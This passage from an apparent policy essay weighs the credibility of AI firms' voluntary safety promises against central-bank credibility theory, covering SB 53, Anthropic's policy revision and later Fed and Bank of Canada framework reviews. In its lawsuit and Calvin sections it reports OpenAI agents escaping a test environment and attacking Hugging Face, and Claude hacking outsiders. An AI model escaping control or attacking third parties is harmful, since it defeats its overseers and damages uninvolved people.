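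The penalties are small. A California Legislature analysis of the bill puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. An earlier draft allowed up to $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In Walsh's terms, p is far below b for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although a public finding that the company broke the law might hurt it more than the fine.

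The law may also encourage vagueness, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise promise but can hardly break a promise to take "appropriate" measures. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail a framework needs. They say that SB 53 leaves companies trusted to design their own safeguards and gives the government some power to check them. They think the state must do more to build up independent evaluation.

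New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it must follow a safety framework, record how and why they change it, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within days of an update. The code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether they sign or not. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million,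 much larger than California's.

### False statements to the public and to investors

Regulators can also act against promises that mislead people. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, which would cover statements about a voluntary policy. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Under older, broader laws, the FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive practices nationwide, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order over its privacy claims.

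California sued OpenAI under its older laws on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July, hundreds of its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier warning signs, did not follow its own policies, and learnt of the attack from Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed controls,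 and said it was strengthening its safeguards.

The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers its narrowness a mistake. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 400 times as large, so the court orders probably matter more than these penalties.

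These are still allegations, but if the state wins, companies will have a strong reason to check what they say about their current practices. A promise about the future is harder to enforce this way. If a company says it monitors its tests and it doesn't, the statement is false when it is made. But a company that promises to pause and later changes its mind has deceived people only if it never meant to pause, or misled them about how binding the promise was. Thomas's account suggests that many Anthropic employees sincerely believed in the policy, which would make it difficult to prove that the company never meant to pause.

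A promise made directly to a public official may be easier to enforce. KQED reports that OpenAI tied its restructuring as a for-profit company to an agreement with California's attorney general. The attorney general has the power to sue and now has a direct interest in whether OpenAI keeps the agreement.

Investors have stronger rights when a company offers shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The legal protection that listed companies usually have for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. But courts often dismiss general claims, such as that a company is committed to safety, as too vague for an investor to rely on. Investors can recover only their own losses, so if a company drops an expensive safety promise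 and its shares rise, they have nothing to sue for, even if the decision puts the public in more danger.

### What voluntary promises contributed to the law

These laws took much of their content from the promises that sceptics dismiss. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks became a basis for regulation in California and elsewhere. Legislators could copy working documents and see which parts companies managed to follow. A promise can therefore help legislators write laws even if nobody should have relied on it.

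Karpf would answer that it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation, and California's experience partly supports this view. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Experts also move between companies and regulators. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives companies' risk summaries. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, but a regulator that depends on such a small group may struggle to stay independent.

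Punishment can also be aimed at broken promises alone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can cut corners to go faster. If cutting corners makes them 1.5 times as fast, developers as a group do better to take the risk when the chance of disaster is below about 33%. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone were careful, but competition pushes them to cut corners. Punishing all risk-taking does harm in the low-risk range, and a regulator often cannot tell which range applies. In the model, it works better to let developers choose whether to promise one another to be safe, and to punish only those who break that promise. This supports the sceptics' belief in sanctions but not their low opinion of voluntary promises. The 33% figure is not a guide to policy,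 though, because a disaster in the model wipes out developers' gains but does not hurt bystanders.

### Weak rules that backfire

A badly placed rule can make a product less safe than it would be with no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies the developer of a general model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medicine. Both invest in safety and share the revenue from the finished product.

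Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns each firm 2, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The developer moves first.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist's product only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 for the developer's model and 2.4 for the specialist's product | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

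In the second row, the developer knows that the law will force the specialist to reach 1.8, so it spends nothing on safety, and the final product is less safe than it would be without regulation. The rules in the third row make the product safer and leave both firms better off. Each firm would like to promise the other a larger contribution, and the law makes that promise credible because, without it, each would be tempted to contribute less.

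SB 53 applies to the large developers themselves, so it avoids the mistake in the second row. The third row should interest companies that say they would do more if others did too, because a rule binding all of them could be worth more to each company than the freedom to revise its commitments.

### Governments that change their minds

Outside enforcement works only if the government is willing to enforce. In 1995 the economist Bennett McCallum objected that Walsh's contract merely moves the original problem to the government. The government also gains from surprise inflation, so it may later prefer not to penalise the central banker. Likewise, a government that has threatened to halt an unsafe AI model may hesitate once its own agencies and the stock market depend on the company that built the model.

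Companies' promises can make a government's promise more credible. Acharya, Engle and Wang (2025), in *Strategic Commitments to Decarbonize*, consider a government that cannot subsidise green technology enough, so it promises a high future carbon tax to get firms to invest in cleaner production now. Once they have invested, the government is tempted to set a lower tax, because the high one reduces output. Firms foresee this and invest less. But if some large firms publicly commit to clean technology first, they will emit less later, so the tax will reduce output less. A lower tax will also be enough to persuade the other firms. Both effects make the government's promise easier to believe.

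AI companies that have already built strong safeguards could help a government in the same way, because a law requiring those safeguards would disrupt them less. But Acharya and colleagues find that firms' commitments cannot replace the carbon tax. Where politics keeps the tax too low, the commitments do not improve welfare and can reduce it by putting green technology in the wrong places.

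## What a revision reveals about a company's motives

A company that found a flaw in its promise can give the same explanation for revising it as a company that only wants to escape it. Observers therefore have to ask how often each kind of company would act as this one did. Economists worked out a way to do this in the 1980s, when the public could not tell whether a central banker who promised low inflation meant it.

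### Reputation when motives are hidden

Barro and Gordon's repeated game assumes that everyone knows what the central bank wants. In Backus and Driffill's *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), people instead learn what the bank wants by watching it. Barro's *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (1986) takes the same approach with arithmetic that is easier to follow.

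In Barro's model, a committed banker always delivers zero inflation. An uncommitted banker has exactly the same view of the costs and benefits of inflation but cannot bind himself, so each year he does whatever then looks best. People see only the inflation rate. One year of high inflation proves that the banker is uncommitted, and nobody trusts him again. After a year of zero inflation, people raise their estimate that he is committed. If that estimate was α, and an uncommitted banker would have delivered zero inflation with probability p, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

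α / [α + (1 − α)p]

If an uncommitted banker was certain to deliver zero inflation too, p is 1 and the estimate does not move.

A central banker who isn't committed to low inflation has a reason to imitate one who is, because people who trust him will expect little inflation and he can surprise them later. This reason weakens as his term runs out. Suppose he would produce 10% inflation if left to himself, the discount rate is 10% a year, and people initially see a 9% chance that he is committed.

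| Years left after this one | Estimated chance that he is committed | Chance that an uncommitted banker still delivers zero inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 9% | 100% |
| 3 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 46% |
| 1 | 30% | 35% |
| 0 | 55% | 0% |

The estimates in the lower rows apply only if inflation has been zero every year so far. In the few years before the final one, the uncommitted banker gains as much from cheating now as from waiting another year, so nobody can predict what he will do.

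Until then, people learn nothing from his good record, because both kinds of banker would have the same one. Likewise, they learn nothing from a company keeping its promise to pause during years when no pause was due. Anthropic's old policy had never forced a pause by the time the company replaced it.

In each of the last four years of the model, people expect 4.5% inflation and the committed banker delivers zero, so jobs are lost. Backus and Driffill similarly conclude in the abstract of their 1984 working paper that trying to reduce inflation may cause a recession even if prices adjust freely. A sincere AI company may likewise bear the burden of its safeguards while many people go on doubting it. In *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (1985), Backus and Driffill also make the government unsure how the public will react, so each side learns about the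 other. That seems realistic for AI, since Karnofsky did not foresee how people would respond to changes in the policy.

In Barro's model, a committed central banker never inflates, so a single lapse proves that a banker isn't committed. Revising a safety policy is weaker evidence that a company is insincere, because sincere companies sometimes revise theirs too.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a company is sincere, meaning that it would drop a promise only after learning that the promise was flawed, and a 40% chance that it is an opportunist, which would drop a promise when keeping it became expensive. Suppose also that 30% of sincere companies and 90% of opportunists would revise the promise. Of the companies that revise, 60% of the sincere ones and 10% of the opportunists add a costly safeguard at the same time. These figures are invented. Among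 100 such companies, the observer would expect the following numbers.

| What the company does | Sincere companies | Opportunists | Chance that the company is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (before the observer sees what it does) | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Keeps the promise | 42 | 4 | 91% |
| Revises it | 18 | 36 | 33% |
| Revises it and adds the safeguard | 10.8 | 3.6 | 75% |
| Revises it and adds nothing | 7.2 | 32.4 | 18% |

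A revision alone cuts the observer's belief that the company is sincere from 60% to 33%, because opportunists are three times as likely to revise. Adding the safeguard raises it to 75%, because sincere revisers are six times as likely to add one. A company can therefore be more credible after a revision than before it, as the defenders of Anthropic's change hope, if sincere revisers are more than three times as likely as opportunists to add the same safeguard. If half of the opportunists would also add it, belief would recover only to 37.5%.

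Much of the argument about Anthropic can be restated in terms of these percentages. Karnofsky thinks the old promise was so badly designed that a sincere company would very likely have replaced it. If 80% of sincere companies would have done so, a revision by itself lowers belief in the company's sincerity only from 60% to 57%. Some people outside the company agree with him. Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher davidad, who thinks voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to a multilateral agreement, but no longer do.

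Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable, which also implies a high figure. If he is right, Anthropic's decision to drop the policy reveals little about its motives, and its decision to publish an unworkable promise and reassure people with it would reveal more.

Observers who start with very different views of a company's sincerity will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. On the figures in the table, someone who starts 90% sure that the company is sincere falls to 75% after the revision and rises to 95% after the safeguard. Someone who starts at 10% falls to 4% and then rises to 18%. Both have reasoned correctly, so a company should not expect one good act to win over people who never believed it.

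### What makes a signal convincing

A safeguard distinguishes sincere companies from opportunists only if opportunists find it more burdensome. Suppose it costs 8 units in lost sales, and being believed is worth 5. A sincere company values the extra safety at 4, which reduces its cost to 4. That is less than being believed is worth, so it adopts the safeguard. An opportunist values the safety at 1, so its cost is still 7 and it does not adopt the safeguard.

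If being believed becomes worth 8, perhaps because customers and regulators care more, both companies adopt the safeguard and observers can no longer tell them apart. The same happens if better technology cuts the lost sales from 8 to 5. So the amount a company spends is a poor guide to its motives unless observers also know what it stood to gain.

Safety practices benefit AI companies. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Safety improves if they adopt it, but the recruiting benefit also gives opportunists a reason to copy it, so the practice becomes weaker evidence of sincerity. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds a smaller doubt, that candidates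 who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that had little to do with their choice.

### Experiments on leaders who back down

Political scientists have tested how people react when leaders break their word. Past cases are a poor guide to this because leaders avoid threats they expect to regret, so the most damaging reversals rarely happen. For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) therefore ran experiments within public opinion surveys. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. In some versions the US president threatened to send troops and then did not, while in others he stayed out from the start.

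*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) summarises, then extends, an earlier finding that approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had made an empty threat. It also reports that 72% gave the inconsistency itself as their reason for disapproving, or 61% after excluding people who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation.

In a 2012 study, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested whether an excuse would reduce the disapproval that presidents usually face for backing down from a threat. When the president backed down after saying he had received new information, 39% of respondents approved, compared with 33% for a president who had never threatened to intervene. That difference was not statistically significant, but the usual penalty for backing down had disappeared.

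Levy and colleagues then tested broken promises in both directions. They recruited 2,226 people online in the summer of 2014 and randomly assigned each to read one of six versions of the invasion story, about 370 per version.

| What the president said | What he did | Approval with no reason given | Approval if he had new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
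| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | not tested |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A president who gave no explanation lost 22 points of approval for dropping the threat and 12 for breaking the promise to stay out. A president who dropped the threat citing new information had approval 14 points higher than one who had stayed out all along. Citing new information also nearly removed the penalty for sending troops after promising not to.

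This is encouraging for a company with a good reason to revise, but survey respondents were simply told that the president had new information and that military experts agreed with the change. Critics of an AI company doubt whether its reason is genuine, and they have no neutral party to tell them. A follow-up survey tested the two parts of the excuse separately and found that each helped, new intelligence slightly more than expert agreement. Expert agreement is easier for outsiders to check, because experts can speak for themselves.

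Anthropic's broken promise could be compared to either kind. Going ahead after promising to stop looks like sending troops after promising to stay out, which people penalized less. But Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have understood the promise to stay out as temporary, whereas the threat to send troops named the event that would trigger it. An if-then commitment also names its trigger, so people may be harsher on a company that drops one.

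The respondents were also younger and better educated than Americans in general, though the results were similar across groups. Levy and colleagues also asked whether future promises would be believed, which is a separate question from whether people approve of the president. Worry that other countries would not believe future American promises explained much of the disapproval, while doubts about the president's competence mattered less consistently.

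### Broken trust and deception

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied how trust recovers. Some participants experienced untrustworthy behaviour alone, and others experienced the same behaviour together with deception. A consistent run of trustworthy actions could restore trust after untrustworthy behaviour alone, but deceived participants never fully recovered their trust, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of trustworthy actions. A promise to change made recovery significantly faster, though earlier deception weakened this effect.

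Anthropic's chance of regaining trust may depend on whether people think it changed its mind or misled them from the beginning. Thomas's account, in which employees expected the policy to hold, suggests a change of mind. Habryka leans toward thinking that people were misled. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, he says he would be surprised if the senior employees who had reassured him now claimed to have been deceived, since they had drafted the policy themselves. He also says they benefited greatly because the policy made it socially acceptable to work at Anthropic. People who drafted the policy could hardly claim not to have known about its amendment clause, though drafting it does not prove that they expected to abandon it.

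Laboratory relationships are short and the stakes are small, so the experiment can't show how long such distrust would last in an industry. It does suggest that a company is safer admitting it broke a promise than having people discover that it never made the promise they thought it had made.

### How Anthropic's revision looks under the test

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. By then it had already trained a model of the class it calls Mythos, more capable than anything it was selling, according to *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an account of Amodei's later statements on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Outsiders couldn't see this at the time, but it fits a company abandoning a promise because keeping it was about to become expensive. However, Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for a year, so the new model can't have been the original reason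 for it. Anthropic also kept the model from the general public until June, when its safeguards were ready, although its policy no longer required it to wait.

Anthropic's stated reasons are weaker evidence of whether it is sincere or opportunistic. Either kind of company could have blamed competition, since both have competitors. The claim that tests of biological risk proved ambiguous is better evidence, because other scientists can examine the trials and dispute the claim.

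The direction of Anthropic's changes counts somewhat against it. A developer that revises its rules only because of what it has learned should sometimes find that a rule was too weak and accept a more burdensome one. Anthropic mostly loosened the rules that could have delayed its models and tightened those on disclosure and oversight. In his review of how the old policy had worked, Zvi adds to Anthropic's list of failings that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. But a company acting on Karnofsky's belief that targets should be achievable would make much the same changes, so this evidence is not decisive.

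In return, Anthropic took on Risk Reports and a limited form of outside review. These take work and expose the company to criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that in October METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk assessments, though it agreed that the risk was low. An opportunist would dislike such scrutiny but could probably tolerate it, because the reports do not themselves stop a launch. They are a modest signal of the company's motives, and nothing in the February policy was as large a sacrifice as a pause would have been.

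### Calvin and Amodei on costly acts

In October 2026, a leaked bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress angered Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate known for investigating AI companies. He publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine of its actions from the past year. According to 凤凰网, he argued that if OpenAI had done the same things, Anthropic's staff would have taken them as proof of greed.

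According to Mowshowitz, Calvin first complained about how fast Anthropic was building. It had formed a team to design its own chips, agreed to computing deals worth $500 billion, put heavy computing power into speeding up AI research, and let Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also criticized the February revision and the separate compliance framework for California, which he said set no binding rules for internal use of models.

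The remaining three were about what Anthropic had told others. After incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, the company wrote a letter to Congress blaming "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from it. It also said that "you can't do safety from second place". Its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law while making it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

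Amodei replied at length with a list of acts he called "pro-safety and commercially costly to us". According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), they included holding back Mythos for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. He also cited Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and export controls, its strict biological filters, its dispute with the Pentagon, an essay on AI policy, its detailed public reports on its models, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. He called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better.

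To judge a company's motives, it helps to ask how much more likely each act is from a sincere company than from an insincere one. This is more useful than adding up the two lists of nine, since each man chose his own examples. Amodei has a good answer on chips and computing deals, because a sincere company that believed it had to stay at the frontier would need them too. His answer on the bill is weaker, because a sincere company has less reason to make it hard for a government to stop dangerous models. The draft therefore deserves more weight than the size of the computing deals.

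His own examples vary just as much. A selfish company might also block help with biological weapons, because a catastrophe would ruin it, although Anthropic's customers have complained that its filters block too much. A company might support SB 53 because the law also binds its rivals. Turning away Chinese-controlled buyers loses sales but pleases the US government. The Pentagon dispute is harder to explain by self-interest, since Anthropic could have avoided it by giving a powerful customer what it wanted. Outsiders could also see the consequences, including the warning to investors about lost business.

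Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a great deal through these acts and does not think any of them was a scheme. But he believes that other considerations, some of them hidden from the public, forced the company to act in several cases. A forced act may still make people safer, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do with a free choice.

The LessWrong writer So8res (2026), a harsher critic, would not accept sacrifices as a sufficient test. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence because they cannot stop the race has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that create the race. By that standard, Anthropic could be sincere about every item on Amodei's list and still fall far short. The Bayesian example can't settle this objection because it models sincerity as a fixed property and leaves out how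 much a sincere company ought to sacrifice.

### The November delay as a signal

Amodei announced the pretraining delay almost six weeks after this exchange. On its face, the delay is the kind of evidence Calvin had found missing. A company in a close race loses part of its lead by delaying, and an opportunist should mind that loss more than a company that also values the extra safety.

Outsiders can't easily check most of what Anthropic gave up by delaying. The original November start date comes from Amodei. A training run can also start late because chips, data or research are not ready, and a company could present such a delay as caution. Nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic did this, but observers can't rule it out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay covers pretraining, not all of the company's research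 and development, so Anthropic could have put some of the time to commercial use. Customers also kept access to the models Anthropic already sells, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

The company also chose to announce the delay after its stock market listing, when the news could no longer reduce what it received for those shares. The listing had just raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Nolan calls the delay Anthropic's first major public decision about a model release since trading began, and notes that it came amid growing criticism from safety researchers. That criticism would have made being believed more valuable to the company.

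The share price rose 7% that morning, but the delay may still have cost the company money. Even if the announcement caused the rise, the price reflects both the cost of waiting and any gain from greater trust, and a sincere company should expect a net gain when a signal works. But if investors reward delays generally, opportunists will want to announce them too.

Suppose that before the announcement, an observer saw a 50% chance that Anthropic was sincere. If 60% of sincere companies and 30% of opportunists would announce such a delay, the observer's estimate rises to 67%. Now suppose that embedded evaluators confirmed that the run had been ready to start in November, and that only 5% of opportunists would delay under those conditions. The estimate would then rise to 92% instead of 67%. Anthropic already has evaluators working inside the company, so it seems able to provide this confirmation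 without publishing its training plans.

A written standard for ending the delay would also help, because outsiders can't tell what progress would satisfy Amodei in January. According to Zvi, Karnofsky says he has a document that sets out when he would favour a unilateral pause. While it stays private, outsiders can't check a pause, or the lack of one, against it. An extension in January would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks, because Anthropic would lose more of its lead and disappoint investors who now expect the training to begin.

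## Central banks that revised their frameworks in planned reviews

People often distrust a revised promise because of when it was revised. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when pausing looked likely to become expensive, and the old policy had included no schedule for its replacement. Several central banks avoid part of this problem by scheduling their next review years ahead. If every bank has to reopen its rules every five years, honest and opportunistic banks will both do so, so the reopening itself is no reason for suspicion, though the changes a bank makes may be.

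Economists can check whether people still believe a bank after a revision by comparing long-range inflation expectations with the target in force at the time. If a bank cuts its target from 2.5% to 2% and expectations fall by half a point, people believe the bank. If it raises the target from 2% to 3% and people start to expect 4%, they think the bank will raise it again. Expectations that don't move are harder to interpret, because people may trust the bank or may not have noticed the change.

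### Canada's five-year renewals

The Bank of Canada and the federal government agreed on their first inflation targets in February 1991, when prices were rising by more than 5% a year. They planned to bring inflation down to 2% by the end of 1995. They have kept renewing the agreement, every five years since 2001. The bank sets interest rates independently, but it shares responsibility for the target with the government. A deputy governor explained in the Bank of Canada's *Canada’s monetary policy framework in a world of supply-driven trade-offs* (2026) that the target is the midpoint of a 1% to 3% band and that the bank has some flexibility over how quickly inflation must return to it.

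The renewals have allowed Canada to study alternatives without adopting them. Before the 2011 renewal, the bank considered price-level targeting, which would have required it to make up for every miss. A year of 1% inflation would call for a later year of 3%, so that prices returned to their planned path. The bank declined, saying that the scheme works only if people understand it and trust the bank to follow through, and that it wasn't confident enough of them would (quoted in Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, 2021, *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*).

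The 2021 renewal loosened the agreement slightly. The government kept the 2% target but formally allowed the bank to overshoot it moderately to support employment, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada renews 2% inflation target* (2021). Inflation was already above 4% and passed 8% the following June. The new permission evidently did not stop the bank from raising its interest rate from 0.25% to 5% in about sixteen months.

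The bank gave long notice of the 2026 renewal. In *Tariffs, structural change and monetary policy* (Macklem, 2025), its governor, Tiff Macklem, said he had planned to launch the process in a speech in February 2025, almost two years before the new agreement would take effect. By August he had ruled out changing the 2% inflation target, according to CP24's *Bank of Canada governor will not review 2% inflation target next year* (2025). MPA's *'Now is not the time' to reevaluate BoC's 2% inflation target* quotes him as saying "Now is not the time to question the anchor" and describes this as the bank's first explicit refusal to reconsider the target since 1995.

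The review therefore dealt with narrower questions. The Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework* lists three: how to respond if supply shocks become more frequent, how to measure underlying inflation, and how to treat housing costs, which interest rates affect but cannot fix. The bank held a workshop with outside experts in October 2025 and consulted the public. In June 2026 it reported strong support for the target, according to CP24's *Public support is strong for 2% inflation target, Bank of Canada says* (2026).

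On 5 November 2026, the Canadian government and the Bank of Canada announced a new agreement that keeps the 2% inflation target from January 2027 to December 2031. A weaker target would have been convenient at the time. *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that inflation had reached 3.1% in September and that the bank had just raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years.

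Professional forecasters' long-range inflation expectations for Canada have stayed close to 2% since the late 1990s, even during the surge of 2022. In Dubey's *Bank of Canada aims for flexibility in rate-setting framework review, says Macklem* (2025), Macklem credits the public's familiarity with the target, though as the bank's governor he is not a neutral judge. Canada has also kept the same target for three decades, so its experience doesn't show what happens to expectations when a bank changes the number. It does suggest that a bank can repeatedly reopen an agreement without people coming to expect that the bank will abandon it.

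### The Federal Reserve's make-up rule

The Federal Reserve published its first numerical inflation target, 2%, in January 2012. Officials had privately favoured a similar figure for years. Congress requires the Fed to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, chose the number itself. Unlike the Bank of Canada, the Fed can revise its strategy without the government's agreement.

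Over the next eight years inflation averaged only about 1.5%. The main worry was the effective lower bound, the point near zero below which a central bank cannot usefully cut interest rates because people can hold cash instead. The Fed's rate had been stuck there for seven years after the 2008 financial crisis. Under an ordinary target, a bank aims for 2% regardless of past misses. If inflation falls short in every recession and only returns to 2% in good times, it will average less than 2%. People will come to expect that, and the bank will have even less room to cut rates in the next recession.

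The Fed announced a public review of its strategy in November 2018, held events around the country and a research conference in 2019, and presented the result on 27 August 2020. It adopted what economists call a make-up rule. It would seek inflation that averaged 2% over time, so after a long period below 2%, it would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2% for a while.

Suppose inflation has been 1.5% for five years. If a bank with an ordinary 2% target hits it for the next five years, the ten-year average will be 1.75%. A bank that wants the ten-year average to be 2% must aim for 2.5% instead. To bring the average to 2% after only two more years, it must aim for 3.25%. The Fed never specified the period over which it would average inflation. Two of its former staff economists, Brian Sack and William English, later argued that this vagueness greatly weakened the rule, because people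 could not tell how large an overshoot to expect or how long it would last. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* quotes their criticism.

In theory, the promise helps even before inflation rises, because borrowers respond to the real interest rate, which is the ordinary rate minus the inflation they expect. If the ordinary rate is stuck at zero and people expect 1.5% inflation, the real rate is −1.5%. If they believe the promise and come to expect 2.5%, the real rate falls to −2.5% and borrowing becomes more attractive.

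But the promise is time-inconsistent, in the opposite direction from the one Kydland and Prescott described. During a slump, the bank wants people to expect inflation above 2% later. Once the slump is over, the bank no longer needs that expectation and would rather have 2%. Coibion and colleagues note that Fed staff warned during the review, in September 2019, that the benefits would depend on whether people understood the rule and believed that future policymakers would follow through.

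In 2020 the Fed also changed its approach to employment. It had tried to limit deviations from maximum employment in both directions, which allowed it to raise interest rates when the job market looked too strong. It replaced "deviations" with "shortfalls", which many people took to mean that it would no longer raise rates because of a strong job market alone.

| | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
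| Inflation goal | 2% | 2% on average over time | 2% |
| After a long period below 2% | Return to 2% | Probably aim moderately above 2% for some time | Return to 2% |
| Employment | Limit deviations from the maximum | Limit shortfalls from the maximum | Employment may exceed estimates of the maximum without necessarily threatening stable prices |
| Interest rates near zero | No special provision | A frequent constraint that shapes the strategy | One possible difficulty among many |

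### How many people noticed

The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland was already running a daily survey of American households, and Coibion and colleagues added questions about the Fed the day before the announcement. They surveyed about 1,000 people that day, 1,000 on the day of the announcement and 1,500 the day after. The share who had heard any news about the Fed or monetary policy rose from 24% to 33% and then fell. Fewer than half of those who had heard something said it was about a new strategy.

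People who had heard news of the Fed's announcement were no more likely than others to pick the new strategy from a list. Respondents most often thought the Fed's main objectives were a strong dollar and cheap borrowing for the government. A year later, 30% identified average inflation targeting as the Fed's strategy, up from 23% just after the announcement, but more people still chose ordinary inflation targeting.

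Coibion and colleagues tested whether explaining average inflation targeting would change what people expected. They randomly gave some people a short explanation of it, others an explanation of ordinary inflation targeting, and the rest nothing. Both explanations lowered people's medium-term inflation expectations by about the same amount. After years of inflation below 2%, a believable promise to make up the shortfall should have led people to expect higher inflation than ordinary targeting would.

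A similar experiment in Germany had a different result. *Would Households Understand Average Inflation Targeting?* found that people who learned about such a strategy for the European Central Bank (ECB) did expect higher inflation. When they were also given information about inflation in the near future, they adjusted their forecasts as the bank would have wanted, especially if they already trusted it. An explanation may therefore work best on people who already trust the institution giving it.

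Financial markets were paying attention, but several of the measures that Coibion and colleagues checked moved the wrong way. Real interest rates rose after the announcement, when the rule should have lowered them. Most households did not lose faith in the Fed over its 2020 change, but most also did not know about it. Together with the market response, this makes the change weak evidence that people will accept a well-run revision.

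### Whether the rule delayed tightening in 2021

The Fed had prepared for low inflation, but within a year it faced the highest inflation in four decades. Inflation passed 2% in March 2021 and reached about 6% by December. The Fed kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022.

Critics partly blame the new strategy for the Fed's slow response to inflation. In September 2020, the Fed had issued guidance based on the strategy, saying it would hold rates near zero until employment reached its maximum and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to moderately exceed that level for some time. Inflation met its condition in 2021, but the Fed did not think employment had. In 2023, Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair, argued that both the strategy and this guidance had made the Fed slow to respond. Christina Romer, a Berkeley economist, told a Brookings panel in 2024 that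 the framework "almost didn't recognize" that very high inflation could happen.

Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair at the time, gives a simpler explanation in *Monetary Policy and the Fed’s Framework Review* (Powell, 2025). The Fed, he says, expected the surge to fade by itself, as did most other central banks and private forecasters. He calls the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot "irrelevant" because the inflation that arrived was neither deliberate nor moderate. On his account, the Fed would have made the same mistake under its old strategy.

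Other central banks offer a rough comparison.

| Central bank | First rise in rates after the pandemic | Make-up rule |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2021 | No |
| New Zealand | October 2021 | No |
| United Kingdom | December 2021 | No |
| Canada | 2 March 2022 | No |
| United States | 16 March 2022 | Yes |
| Euro area | July 2022 | No, though it could tolerate a moderate, temporary overshoot |

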